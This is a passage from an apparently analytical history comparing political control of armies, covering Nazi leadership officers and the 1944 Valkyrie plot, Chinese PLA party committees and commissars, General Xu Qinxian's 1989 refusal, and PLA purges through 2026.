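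Some commanders promoted indoctrination without prompting. In February 1943 General Ferdinand Schörner forbade his officers to drone through prepared texts or give pretentious lectures that sent soldiers to sleep. He also wanted party officials serving in his corps to work quietly among the men in the bunkers, though he insisted that this was not spying. The high command circulated his order as a model.

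Hitler's directive of 22 December 1943 set up a National Socialist leadership staff in the high command of the Wehrmacht, under General Hermann Reinecke. The directive refers to leadership officers as though they already existed. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the high command, defined their posts on 6 February 1944. Each headquarters down to the division received a full-time leadership officer. At lower levels, down to the battalion, an officer on the staff did the work part-time.

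Keitel wanted unconditional National Socialists with strong personalities, outstanding front-line records and experience in political teaching. Party membership was desirable but not compulsory. Reinecke and Martin Bormann, the head of the Party Chancellery, could propose candidates and object to them. In May 1944 Bormann tightened the vetting so that the party's opinion of a man would decide whether he could serve.

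Willy Ruder, who ran the Party Chancellery's working staff on leadership officers, counted 1,074 full-time officers on 20 December 1944, against 1,251 authorised posts. Roughly 47,000 more served part-time, about 43,000 of them in the army. Of the army's 623 full-time men, 586 were reservists and 556 belonged to the party, so the typical full-timer was a party member called up for the war. Part-timers were typically battalion officers who took on the work as an extra duty. The party also recorded how many leadership officers had left the churches, after it learned that some commanders had given ideological work to theologians.

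### How they differed from Soviet commissars

Keitel left sole responsibility for the troops' political education with the commander. The leadership officer was the commander's specialist adviser, and the provisional guidelines of February 1944 required him always to act on the commander's behalf and under his instructions. He answered directly to the commander, whereas his predecessors had worked under the staff's intelligence section. In practice he organised lectures and discussions, distributed reading matter and suggested ways to keep up the troops' political zeal.

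| | Commissar, 1918 | Zampolit, 1950s | Leadership officer, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say over orders | Countersigned them, and could stop one he thought treasonable | None | None |
| Main concern | The commander's loyalty and the troops' obedience | The unit's politics, discipline and morale | The troops' beliefs |
| Reported to | The Military Council above | His commander and the zampolit above | His commander |

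The Party Chancellery worried that soldiers would dismiss the new officers as spies, and it did not want them to look like copies of the Soviet commissar. Besson still thinks the structural resemblance is obvious. Like the Bolsheviks, the party wanted an army that belonged to it, but the high command had given the new officers almost none of the commissar's powers. Besson suspects that the generals, though they broadly agreed with Hitler, were protecting their chain of command from outsiders.

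### How Valkyrie turned obedience against Hitler

Some senior officers opposed Hitler before any of these posts existed. A defence of the officer corps published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1956 reports that Halder was about to order Hitler's seizure in late September 1938 when news came that the British prime minister would fly to Munich to negotiate. The story rests on what Halder told the article's writer after the war, when it was in his interest to tell it. The same article calls the oath to Hitler a "holy obligation" and a main reason officers found rebellion so hard. The plotters of 1944 therefore wanted to kill Hitler, because his death would release the army from its oath.

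They also needed troops in Berlin and had far too few supporters to raise a rebellion in the ordinary way. The Replacement Army had an emergency plan, code-named Valkyrie and approved by Hitler, for putting down unrest at home, such as an uprising among the millions of foreign workers in Germany. On a signal from Berlin, the military districts would form combat units out of training schools and reserve battalions and occupy key points.

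General Friedrich Olbricht, one of Fromm's senior subordinates, reworked Valkyrie in 1943 with Henning von Tresckow and Claus von Stauffenberg, two officers of the General Staff. The conspirators also prepared orders to follow the official ones, announcing that Hitler was dead, accusing a clique of party leaders of trying to seize power, and telling the army to take over ministries, radio stations and the offices of the SS, the party's own armed force. A sincere Nazi could carry out these orders believing he was saving the regime.

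In the summer of 1944 Stauffenberg became Fromm's chief of staff. The districts were used to receiving orders from the holder of that post, who also attended Hitler's briefings. On 20 July he left a bomb under the map table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and flew back to Berlin, convinced that Hitler was dead.

Fromm had the authority to start Valkyrie, but he telephoned Keitel, heard that Hitler had survived, and refused to take part. The conspirators locked him up and sent out their orders in his name and that of Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, a retired officer who had joined the plot. District headquarters already knew the plan, and the orders arrived over the usual teleprinters from the office that normally sent them. The quickest way to find out that the orders were unauthorized was to telephone Hitler's headquarters.

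### Who was placed to notice

The May 1943 order had put an ideological officer at the headquarters of each military district, so many of the Valkyrie messages probably arrived in a building where one worked. The 1944 guidelines entitled a leadership officer to regular news of the military situation so that he could suggest suitable themes, but not to examine orders before they went out or to delay them. He had no reporting line of his own for raising doubts about his general, although Besson notes that a few leadership officers had personal contacts in the Party Chancellery.

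On 15 July Olbricht alerted troops around Berlin because he expected Stauffenberg to set off the bomb that day. When Stauffenberg did not, Olbricht passed the alert off as an exercise. An inspector with access to the Replacement Army's orders might have asked why it was rehearsing the occupation of the capital without its commander's knowledge. A leadership officer had no reason to ask, because troop movements were not part of his job.

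One man whose job was indoctrination did raise the alarm. Lieutenant Hans Hagen, whom some accounts describe as a leadership officer, had come to lecture the guard battalion in Berlin on the afternoon of 20 July. When the battalion's commander, Major Otto Ernst Remer, received orders to seal off the government quarter, Hagen found them suspicious and went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who sent for Remer. Hagen's belief in the regime clearly mattered, but so did luck. He was in the barracks by chance, he knew people at the ministry, and no rule required him to check an order.

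The Gestapo knew a good deal about the civilian opposition but much less about the officers. In early July 1944 it arrested Julius Leber, a Social Democrat close to Stauffenberg, after an informer reported a meeting with communists. By 18 July it was looking for Carl Goerdeler, the conspirators' choice for chancellor. Heinrich Himmler, who controlled the Gestapo, had met another conspirator in 1943, and historians still disagree about how much he guessed. But Stauffenberg carried explosives into meetings with Hitler more than once in July 1944, which the police would hardly have allowed had they known.

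The army had also largely policed itself. The Abwehr, the military intelligence service, handled its counterintelligence, and Hans Oster, a senior Abwehr officer, had for years used his position to protect the conspirators. Himmler's organisation took over most of the Abwehr only in the first half of 1944. So the Wehrmacht had nothing like the Soviet special departments.

### What stopped the coup

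The conspirators lost about three hours before they sent the first orders, and they cut off Hitler's headquarters only briefly. Keitel was soon telephoning the districts to cancel any orders from Berlin, and in the early evening the radio announced that Hitler was alive. Many commanders had waited to see who was winning, and they could now tell that it was Hitler.

Remer had already posted his men around the ministries when he reached Goebbels, who put him through to Hitler by telephone. Hitler asked whether he recognised his voice and ordered him to crush the revolt. Remer withdrew the cordon and sent his battalion against the plotters. Late that night officers at the Replacement Army's headquarters freed Fromm, who had Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others shot in the courtyard, partly to hide how much he had known about the plot.

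In Paris the coup succeeded for several hours. General Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, the military governor and a conspirator, ordered his troops to arrest more than a thousand members of the SS and its security service, and they obeyed. He released the prisoners when his superior, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, refused to support the revolt.

Remer was the sort of officer the lectures were meant to produce, yet he sealed off the government quarter for the plotters because he thought he was obeying the regime. His loyalty decided his conduct only after Hitler told him by telephone which orders were false. Even then, it is hard to tell whether he acted from conviction or prudence, and harder still with the generals who had hesitated, because a man with no beliefs at all would also have abandoned the plot once he knew Hitler was alive.

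Requiring a commissar's signature might have helped stop the plot, but less than it seems, because the conspirators could have locked up a commissar at Fromm's headquarters as easily as they locked up Fromm, and then used his name too. Commissars in each district would have been harder to bypass, because the plotters would have needed the consent of dozens of party men who were free to telephone Hitler's headquarters.

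### Punishment, and new powers that came too late

Hitler made Himmler commander of the Replacement Army on the day of the attack. Within days the Nazi salute replaced the military one throughout the Wehrmacht. A military court of honour expelled accused officers from the army so that the People's Court, the regime's political tribunal, could try them. Reinecke was a judge at the first trial in August, alongside the court's president, Roland Freisler, and the court had Witzleben and seven others hanged. The regime put about two hundred people to death for the plot and imprisoned relatives of the leading conspirators.

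These measures worked by frightening officers, while the leadership officers' powers changed more slowly. On 3 August Reinecke announced that 20 July had removed the last opponents of a political Wehrmacht, and by December a note in Ruder's files described the armed forces as the party's future "sword arm". Commanders nevertheless remained formally responsible for political education.

On 13 March 1945, eight weeks before Germany surrendered, Hitler ordered leadership officers to start sending their reports to the leadership officer at the headquarters above as well as to their own commanders. Soldiers were to know that they could use leadership officers to give weight to complaints outside the normal channel. Hitler still refused the leadership officers their own chain of command, but they now had some of the zampolit's access to people above the commander. Besson concludes that Hitler meant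 to turn them into informers and doubts that the order had much effect. Around the same time, an attempt to move Reinecke's staff from the high command to the Party Chancellery failed.

### Did the leadership officers matter at the front?

The older view is that soldiers resented the leadership officers and that their work achieved little. Ruder's files contain much evidence for this. He complained of a "very widespread" lack of understanding, which he blamed on old Prussian military tradition, and feared that commanders would merely relabel their existing arrangements. Of 61 General Staff officers who attended the training courses, the party judged none fit for full-time work and 28 unfit for any. The navy and air force did little. But Ruder wanted the party to control the scheme, so he had an interest in stressing how badly the army was running it.

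Géraldine Koenig disputes the older view in the *International Journal of Military History and Historiography*. Using extensive records of frontline units, she finds that political supervision in the last phase of the war was structured and adaptive, and that it grew out of a two-way relationship between the regime and the army. Besson's documents contain some evidence of that relationship. Schörner was running his own version of the system ten months before Hitler's directive, and nearly all the leadership officers were regular members of a unit's staff.

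Besson was cautious about the effects. He wrote that his files show what the party intended, but that nobody had questioned the commanders and that the activists who reported to the Party Chancellery naturally exaggerated their achievements. He allowed that the groups Bormann sent to the most threatened sectors may have delayed a retreat in places. Koenig used unit records, which are much closer to daily practice, though some of the same caution applies where leadership officers described their own work.

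The system could also have been well organised and still made little difference to the fighting. Hardesty finds that the officer corps kept its cohesion and fighting power through the long retreats after Stalingrad. Those retreats began a year before Keitel created the full-time posts, so the army was already holding together without leadership officers. Their presence in units that kept fighting in 1945 does not show that they were the reason those units fought on.

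## How party committees share command in the Chinese military

In the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, the party takes part before an order is drafted. The Red Army commissar of 1918 judged an order that an officer had already drafted, and German leadership officers had no part in orders. A PLA brigade commander takes important decisions to a committee of party members, argues for his plan and votes along with the others. This collective decision is a control device. The commander's order carries out what a party body has already decided, so the party does not approve the order itself.

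The commander has a vote on the committee, so he cannot complain that an outsider overruled him. The commissar loses the veto that commissars had in 1918, because the committee decides by majority and the other members can outvote him.

### Three institutions and a small committee

Mao Zedong set up party committees in battalions and regiments in 1927 to keep up morale and stop retreating units from falling apart. The source for this history is *Party on the Bridge* (Quanticle, 2024), a blog review of Benson and Yang's think-tank report of the same name on commissars in the Chinese navy. The party gave up shared command only once, briefly, in the late 1930s. According to The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'* (2023), disloyalty rose almost at once and Mao soon reversed the decision. The army had just entered an alliance with the Nationalists, its former enemies, which could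 also have been a cause of the disloyalty.

The modern system has three parts:

- The party committee leads the unit and makes its major decisions.
- The political commissar heads the unit jointly with the commander, under the committee's leadership.
- The political departments do the daily work of education, inspection and punishment.

*PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US Army's T2COM, shows a political officer, a party committee and a political department in brigades and in the group armies above them. Smaller units do not have all three. A battalion has a political instructor and a "grassroots" party committee but no political department. A company has a party branch, and a platoon has a party small group but no political officer.

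At regimental level and above, a standing committee of about five or six leading members runs the unit day to day. Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, describes it as the unit's supreme decision-making body, responsible for all "major issues" in military affairs, political work, personnel readiness and logistics. That phrase could cover almost anything, and Quanticle notes that there is little public guidance on what counts as major, or on what happens if members disagree about whether a question needs a vote. The Soviet quarrel of 1957 was also over a vague phrase, "orders and commands".

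From the company upwards, the political officer serves as party secretary and the commander as his deputy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*. Liang (2021) explains in *The State of Party Building in the PLA after Xi Jinping's Military Reform* that this arrangement lets the party keep commanders politically correct and control how they make military decisions. The commander is therefore the political officer's equal as head of the unit but ranks below him in the party committee.

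Some secretaries know little about the force they lead. Andrew Erickson (2025) reports that Vice Admiral Leng, identified early that year as secretary of the navy's party committee, had spent his career in the army. But many political officers began as junior commanders, and some switch between command and political posts later. Lim cites a 2021 analysis of the air force's past commissars, in which five had held senior commands before taking the post and three went on to command the whole air force.

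Once the committee has decided, the commander carries out the military part of the decision and the commissar the political part. Chinese regulations call this a division of responsibility between a unit's heads under the committee's unified leadership. In *The Development of Party Command of the Army*, the Taiwanese officer Chen thought the 2003 regulations sharpened a contradiction between unified leadership and divided responsibility. If an exercise goes badly, for example, the commander can blame the committee's plan, and the committee can blame the way the commander carried it out.

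The party has tried to ensure that committees' decisions are carried out. PLA Daily (2021), the military's official newspaper, explained that new rules on party committees had replaced the heading "deliberation and decision" with "decision and execution". Its commentator warned that a decision nobody carries out is worth nothing and damages the committee's authority.

### A brigade ordered to move

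Suppose a brigade receives an order at noon to move 300 kilometres to the coast by the following evening. Its party committee cannot vote against the move, because it is subordinate to the group army's committee. But it can decide how to carry it out, including which battalions leave first, what ammunition they draw and who stays behind.

PLA Daily says committee members should settle the agenda, prepare proposals, give advance notice, consult one another, debate, vote and record a resolution. One unit's committee refused to make a decision if the facts were unclear, experts had not assessed the proposal, members had not debated it or the procedure broke the rules. These precautions are sensible for buying equipment or choosing a battalion commander, but a brigade with thirty hours to move would have to complete them in an afternoon.

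The brigade's staff drafts the plan and the committee reviews it. According to T2COM, the commissar then approves the plan on the party's behalf and the commander gives final approval. The commander organises the march, while the commissar explains the mission to the troops, keeps discipline and deals with soldiers' problems at home.

The rules are less clear if the commander and the commissar disagree about which battalion should lead. T2COM says major decisions need both to agree, whereas Quanticle describes a majority vote. Both may be right in practice, since Quanticle adds that committee members usually settle the matter beforehand and the vote is a formality.

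A contested vote would probably depend on the commander's subordinates. Quanticle lists the members of a warship's committee as the captain, the senior political officer, his deputy and the executive officers for operations and logistics. If five people vote, the two political officers need the vote of one of the captain's subordinates to win. Lim reports that some scholars consider the commissar the weaker partner for this reason, though he finds the evidence uncertain. The subordinates also have to consider their careers, because party committees handle promotions and give weight to the political officer's evaluations.

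If a flood destroys a bridge during the night and leaves half the column exposed on a narrow road, the commander can reroute it without calling a meeting. T2COM says either the commander or the political officer may decide alone in urgent circumstances, while Lim and Quanticle mention this power only for the commander. The commander must afterwards refer the decision to the party committee for "review and inspection".

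By then the brigade has taken the other road, so the review cannot prevent the move, but it can affect what the commander does next time. He has to judge, in the dark and in a hurry, whether a committee led by the commissar will later agree that he faced an emergency, and there is no public definition of one. Quanticle doubts that many captains would take a chance shot at an enemy ship under those conditions unless their own ship were in danger. He gives no example of a captain who held back, so this is a guess about incentives, though a reasonable one.

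The commissar can also report on the commander through a separate chain of command, which runs to the commissar of the next higher unit and bypasses the commander, as the zampolit's did. T2COM says the commissar has no specific input into the commander's evaluation but does report on the commander's loyalty. Lim says the commissar also comments on the commander's performance to the commander's direct superior. But a commissar who voted for a bad plan has a reason to leave it out of his report, as the Red Army commissar of 1941 did once he shared responsibility for the fighting.

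### Why the navy sent senior officers to sea

Chinese warships had captains, commissars and party committees, yet for a decade or more the navy did not trust these leaders with important missions. *Blue Water Command* (Martinson, 2023) uses Chinese military newspapers to show that units put a more senior officer, a "mission commander", on board. Officially he was there to safeguard the mission, but the captain could do nothing without his consent. In October 2013, the deputy commander of the frigate *Changzhou*'s flotilla was in charge when the ship patrolled close to Japanese forces in the East China Sea during a storm.

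Chinese submarines had carried senior officers from headquarters since at least 1976, and around 2010 one flotilla required at least three on every long voyage. China Brief's *Trust, Confidence, and Competency in PLA Navy Submarine Command* reports that these officers often formed a temporary party committee at sea. They already outranked the boat's own officers, and the committee put them above those officers in the party as well.

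Mission commanders sometimes helped. In early 2014 an underwater wave pushed a submarine down almost to the depth at which its hull would fail, and Martinson credits the mission commander's quick thinking with saving it. But some senior submariners were spending 90 to 110 days a year at sea, and the navy did not have enough of them to supervise every ship in a war. Chinese critics also complained that the practice held back the development of young captains and of the party committees that should have made the decisions at sea. In 2017 one flotilla began sending captains out without mission commanders, starting with the destroyer *Haikou*. In early 2018 the navy's party committee banned mission commanders on individual ships.

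These senior officers were mostly experienced former captains, which suggests that the navy worried more about skill and judgement than about treason. A ship's party committee is poorly suited to address that worry because it cannot supply experience its members lack. According to China Brief, submarine captains probably gained little freedom from the ban. In 2022 the deputy commissar of one flotilla wrote that a submarine unable to report during an emergency must do so promptly afterwards, so that Xi Jinping's decisions are fully implemented.

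Commissars sometimes command in action. Lim cites the frigate *Yingtan*, whose commissar directed the fight against Vietnamese forces in place of the captain at Johnson South Reef in March 1988. The navy now requires its commissars to study naval operations and pass examinations, partly so that they can take over if the captain is hurt.

### Separate inspectors for discipline and money

A party committee is badly placed to investigate its own decisions. Until 2016 the military had a similar conflict of interest at the top. The General Political Department managed officers' careers and also housed the inspectors who investigated officers, so an officer who had bribed his way to a promotion could expect the department that had promoted him to investigate.

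Xi leads the party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. China Daily (2016) reported that he had replaced the four general headquarters, which ran staff work, politics, logistics and armaments, with 15 agencies under the Commission. A defence ministry spokesman said the change would strengthen the party's absolute leadership and help the Commission work better.

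| Function | Before the reforms | After January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Party organisation, political education, personnel | General Political Department | Political Work Department |
| Investigating breaches of party discipline | General Political Department | Discipline Inspection Commission |
| Military courts and prosecutors | General Political Department | Political and Legal Affairs Commission |
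| Auditing accounts | General Logistics Department, until 2014 | Audit Office |

The discipline inspectors open cases against party members, including commissars, and the auditors trace how units spend money. Neither group votes on a brigade's plans. Both work openly and after the event, unlike the informers of the Soviet special departments, and both send their own people into units instead of relying on the units' reports.

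*A Comparative Study of the General Political Department and the Political Work Department* (Chen) argues that the reform was meant to stop one body from supervising its own work and to give the Commission's chairman real power. *The Organisation and Functions of the Political Work Department after the Reform* (Chen and Zhang, 2019) adds that the reform weakened the political department's ability to monitor the army. The department is now one of three parallel bodies, alongside the discipline and legal commissions.

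The inspectors became independent of the political department but not of the military leadership. Asia Society's *Military* (2024) explains that the head of discipline inspection sits on the Commission alongside the generals, and that the senior vice-chairman, himself a general, usually leads the group that oversees political inspections across the PLA. If the inspectors suspected that vice-chairman, only the chairman could back them.

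### One person at the top

Lim describes the Central Military Commission as the party committee at the highest level. Under the "chairman responsibility system", its chairman, Xi Jinping, carries overall responsibility for the Commission's work and has the final say. The other members cannot bind him with a vote the way a brigade's party committee can bind its commander. In *The Vertical Development of Modernised Military Organisation*, Chen and Zhang (2020) call the system the "top-level design" of Xi's reforms, which strengthens his absolute leadership and command of the forces.

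According to Chen and Zhuang's study of the 2021 Political Work Regulations, the rule addressed a fear that the person who nominally held power over the military had lost it. The party issued those regulations in February 2021 but did not publish the full text. Xi cut the Commission from eleven members to seven in 2017, and Asia Society identifies the Commission's General Office, which controls the flow of information, as an important centre of his power.

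Breaking the rule has become a grave charge. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* discusses the accusation that Zhang Youxia, the Commission's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of staff, had "seriously" trampled on and harmed the system. Their fall is part of a longer series of purges.

The committees below the Commission have also become weaker. Becker and Waidelich (2026), in *Sailing Thousands of Miles Without Losing Course*, find that the navy's standing committee still directs its personnel, training, procurement, finances and readiness. But the committee's members now serve shorter terms, and the navy has lost its direct representation on the Commission. These changes appear to have reduced the members' political influence. The reforms also took the services out of the operational chain of command, so the navy's committee prepares the fleet but others command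 its operations. Collective decision-making therefore restrains officers at every level below the chairman, who answers to no military committee.

### The 2025 rules for political officers

On 21 July 2025, PLA Daily announced new regulations on political officers. Tang (2025), in *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System*, reports that they contain 22 provisions in seven sections, and that the Central Military Commission did not publish the text. It released four of the section titles, which concern political loyalty, party principles, fair personnel decisions and leading by example. Tang reconstructed the rest from 18 official articles.

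The articles on loyalty require political officers to obey the party's central leadership, which Tang takes to mean Xi personally, and to take the lead in upholding the chairman responsibility system. They cite the fate of Zhang Guotao, a party founder who challenged Mao in 1935 and lost power. Other articles require them to choose people on merit, refuse favours, report honestly and stay close to ordinary soldiers. One praises political officers on the Long March who noticed that many of the men were marching barefoot and organised a remedy.

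Tang thinks the regulations are aimed above all at personnel management, and more at improper relationships among officers than at embezzlement. This fits Chen and Zhang's warning in 2020 that officers might be loyal to whoever promoted them rather than to the party centre or Xi. The party gave the commissar influence over careers so that he could keep disloyal men out of command, but he can also use it to build a personal following or take bribes.

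Five of the eight official case studies show political officers taking part in or leading frontline training and operations, and some describe them moving into command posts. Tang considers these stories partly propaganda but also a sign that the leadership expects more military skill from its commissars. Without the text, it is impossible to tell who decides whether a commissar has broken the rules, or what happens to him if he has.

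### Cohesion or paralysis

According to T2COM, political officers can give troops a common purpose, notice a soldier's troubles early and make corruption harder to hide. It also warns that the need for the commander and political officer to agree can delay decisions, set them against each other and reward ideology over military skill. It advises American commanders to slow the party committee's decisions in a war and to exploit any tension between the two leaders.

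Lim, a major in the Singapore Army, defends slower decisions, arguing that most military choices are not urgent and that Western commanders already consult their staffs before making them. He compares the commander and commissar to a unit's father and mother, and notes that American commanders accept limits from military lawyers and foreign policy advisers. But those advisers do not vote on the operation or head a committee to which the commander must answer. Lim suggests that the ideal political officer would be one rank junior to the commander and ultimately subordinate to him, which is closer to a Soviet zampolit than to a Chinese commissar.

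The editor of the blog that published Quanticle's review says the system is likely to cause paralysis in battle, though he accepts that procedures may change during combat. The PLA has not fought on a large scale since its 1979 war with Vietnam, and the peacetime cases from the navy, which mostly concern senior officers sent from headquarters, do not show how long a party committee takes to decide in combat.

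The claim about corruption is easier to judge, since commissars and committees were in place throughout the years when officers bought and sold promotions. Xi created separate inspectors because the existing supervision had failed to stop them. The emergency rule addresses part of the criticism about speed. T2COM reports that the PLA is also examining whether artificial intelligence could streamline decisions. Software might shorten the staff's work on a plan, but the committee's members would still have to consider the plan and vote.

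## How loyalty controls in the Chinese military performed, 1989 to 2026

The PLA's political controls have come under strain even without a major war. In May 1989 China's leaders ordered armed troops into Beijing against civilians, and the commander of one of their best armies refused to lead his men there. Since 2023 Xi Jinping has removed dozens of senior officers, mostly on corruption charges. Several of them were responsible for judging other officers' loyalty.

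### General Xu's refusal

In the spring of 1989, students occupied Tiananmen Square for weeks to demand political liberalization. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, decided to end the protest by force. Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 90 miles from the capital. On the afternoon of 18 May, he left the hospital where he had just passed a kidney stone and went to the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region, which oversaw his army.

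The outline of Xu's refusal was known by 2014, when *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) described it from researchers' accounts. Much more detail emerged in November 2025, when a six-hour video of his secret court-martial appeared online. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. The New York Times consulted three historians of the protests, Wu Renhua, Jeremy Brown and Timothy Brook, for *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025), and none doubted that the footage was authentic.

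Most of the testimony came from prosecution witnesses, including the commissars who had dealt with Xu. The commissars had reason to stress how firmly they had responded. Xu complained that many of the statements were made later and attributed to him things he had not said. But he accepted most of the story, which Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives in an abridged transcript.

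Liu Zhenhua, the region's political commissar, explained the situation in Beijing, and a deputy commander assigned the tasks. The 38th was to send 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, with weapons and ammunition, by 20 May. Xu asked what "other weapons" meant and learned that they were heavy machine guns. He objected that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution, that the police should be enough, and that any field troops should stay in the suburbs. He said that the lines were clear in a battle, but here soldiers would be mixed up with the public, and good people with bad. He suggested that the Politburo, the government and the Central Military Commission discuss the matter properly, and said the legislature could too. When his superiors insisted, he replied that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

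The prosecution claimed that Xu had also called it improper to issue such an order in the party's name, which he denied. The claim was dangerous for him because the PLA belongs to the party, and a general who would take such orders only from the state would be rejecting the principle behind the commissar system.

### Did the commissars prevent it, detect it or repair it?

Political vetting did not prevent Xu's refusal. He had belonged to the party since 1956, and his superiors had trusted him with command of the 38th as recently as December 1987. The historian Joseph Torigian thinks Xu may have hoped his concern would reach the leadership and persuade it to slow down. If so, he was a loyal officer giving unwelcome advice, and vetting is not designed to exclude such officers.

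The commissars did not detect Xu's refusal in advance either. One general at the meeting testified that the room fell silent for about a minute because nobody had expected such words from Xu. Nothing in the published transcript suggests that Wang Fuyi, the 38th's commissar, had warned the region about him. Xu had spent the previous two days in hospital, so Wang may have had little to notice.

The commissars did more to repair the damage:

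1. Liu criticised Xu severely and insisted that he at least pass the order on.
2. The region's chief of staff took Xu to a secure telephone. Xu relayed the order to Wang, told him that he could not command the operation himself, and left the others to decide who would.
3. That evening Xu rang Liu to say that he had passed on the order and wanted to hear no more about it.
4. The region asked Wang to change Xu's mind, and Wang failed. Wang's deputy went to the hospital and failed too.
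5. The next day an officer of the 38th begged Xu to stay with the army if it went into Beijing, and he agreed. It was too late, because senior leaders had decided to cut off his contact with the army's officers.
6. On 23 May the leadership dismissed him, and another general took over the 38th.

According to the indictment in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), Xu never told the region's leaders he would carry out the order. This does not contradict the fifth step, since he may have told only his own colleague that he would.

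Because the 38th had a commissar, the leadership could turn to a second leader of the army as soon as the first refused. This was a modest advantage, because a deputy commander could have taken the call in an army without commissars. Political officers were supposed to be especially skilled at persuasion, but their persuasion worked only partly and too late. The leadership solved the problem by dismissing Xu, and it had time to make this work. Crowds blocked the first troops who approached the centre of Beijing, and the army did not force its way in until the night of 3 June, eleven days after Xu lost his command. Under its new commander the 38th shot bystanders as well as people who resisted. Soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in the operation, or thousands by some estimates.

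Xu also made himself easy to replace. He relayed the order, did not obstruct his troops and told the court that the unit should obey even though he was unwilling to take part himself. He received five years in prison. An officer who hid his refusal would have been harder to deal with. Xu Feng, who commanded a division of the 39th Group Army, is said to have kept his men in the quieter eastern suburbs and pretended that his radio was broken. His division also had a commissar, who must have agreed with him, believed him or been unable to make him move.

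Zhou Fengsuo, the director of Human Rights in China, thinks the trial confirms that many soldiers in Beijing opposed the use of force. Xu's case shows dissent in the high command, but one general's testimony can't show how widespread it was in the ranks.

The introduction to the group's translation also states that Xu refused to sign a deployment order, but the testimony describes a spoken order and a spoken refusal. Wu Renhua points out that the leadership gave its martial law orders orally and left no written record. He also suggests that the leadership may have summoned the generals one by one so that they could not share their doubts. The Soviet plotters of August 1991 avoided written orders as well. A rule that a commissar must sign every order does not restrain leaders who give their orders orally.

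### The removals since 2023

The party appointed seven men to the Central Military Commission in 2022. By the end of October 2026 only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, its former chief discipline inspector, were left.

| Date | Officers | What the authorities announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to June 2024 | Li Shangfu, the defence minister, and his predecessor Wei Fenghe | Li lost his post in October; the party expelled both men the following June for bribery |
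| June 2025 | Admiral Miao Hua, head of political work | The legislature removed him from the Commission, seven months after the ministry announced an investigation for "serious violations of discipline" |
| October 2025 | Vice-chairman He Weidong, Miao and seven others | Expulsion for serious breaches of discipline and suspected crimes involving very large sums |
| September 2026 | Vice-chairman Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the chief of staff | Expulsion for forming cliques, disloyalty to the party and taking bribes to help others win promotion |
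| November 2026 | Four major generals | Resignation from the legislature, with no charges |

Gunnell, who studies the Chinese military at the US Army War College, has examined the bribery cases of Wei and Li. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang Youxia as a close ally of Xi. Zhang was expelled eight months after an investigation was announced in January. The official charges in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) do not repeat the earlier accusation that Zhang and Liu had trampled on Xi's final say over the Commission.

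The Central Committee confirmed these expulsions at its Fifth Plenum in October 2026. Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials* includes ministers and financial regulators among the 33, so not all of them were soldiers. UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, which summarises a Japan Times report, lists 16 military figures and several defence industry executives.

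Attendance was also low. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records 162 full members and 117 alternates present, compared with the 205 and 171 elected at the 2022 party congress. The gap reflects deaths, illness and the promotion of alternates to full membership, as well as investigations.

Outside analysts often learn of a case from an officer's absence. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Purges* (2025) included He Weidong in its table before the party had announced anything, because he had not appeared in public since 11 March and had missed a tree-planting ceremony that other Commission members attended. The party confirmed his removal that October. Absence is weaker evidence for lesser-known officers, who may be ill, retired or on assignment, so unofficial totals include both proven cases and guesses.

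The most recent cases involve four major generals who left the legislature in November. According to Okezone's *China Luncurkan Fase Baru Kampanye Antikorupsi* (2026), they had served in the navy, the Rocket Force, a provincial command and the armed police. Observers expect investigations, but the party has not confirmed any.

### The fall of Miao Hua

Miao Hua had run the Political Work Department since 2017, so he supervised both loyalty education and officers' careers. He last appeared in public on 7 October 2024, and the defence ministry announced that November that he was under investigation. Observador's *China destitui almirante Miao Hua de órgão de direção das forças armadas* (2025) notes that the official report of his removal the following June gave no further details. Even after his expulsion, the authorities did not publish what he had done, when or for whom.

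SinoInsider's *Analyzing the purge of He Weidong, Miao Hua* lists the nine officers the party expelled in October 2025. Four came from the political side: Miao Hua, his executive deputy He Hongjun, and the former commissars of the ground force and the navy. The other five were commanders or operational staff officers.

Four of the nine accused were political officers. The PLA pairs commissars with commanders at nearly every level, so about half of the accused would be political officers if corruption had nothing to do with an officer's branch. The count is evidence against the idea that political officers were cleaner than the men they watched, but it does not show that they were more corrupt.

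Miao's fall also cast doubt on his past work, because for seven years his department had helped decide which officers were loyal and fit for promotion. If he sold approvals, a good assessment from those years proves little, since a general who paid for one would have the same records as an honest general.

Because of the 2016 reforms, the party's investigators did not belong to Miao's department. This separation probably helped, but the investigators still needed support from above. The Commission had only four active members when it approved the investigation of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, and the two accused were among them, so in practice Xi and Zhang Shengmin must have approved it.

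Zhang Shengmin has gained most from the campaign. He is now a vice-chairman and, since October 2026, a member of the Politburo, the first man to join it between party congresses in three decades. He started in the artillery, moved into political work, and in 2012 wrote 16 rules on what party cadres in the Second Artillery Corps could say. That corps became the Rocket Force, one of the branches that lost the most officers. Nobody has publicly accused him of anything, but he built his career in the same system as the men he investigated. UA.News reports that he may be held responsible if officers he recommends turn out to be corrupt.

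### Commissars with careers of their own

Some of these cases make sense if commissars have become part of the army's own career system, where their influence over promotions is worth money.

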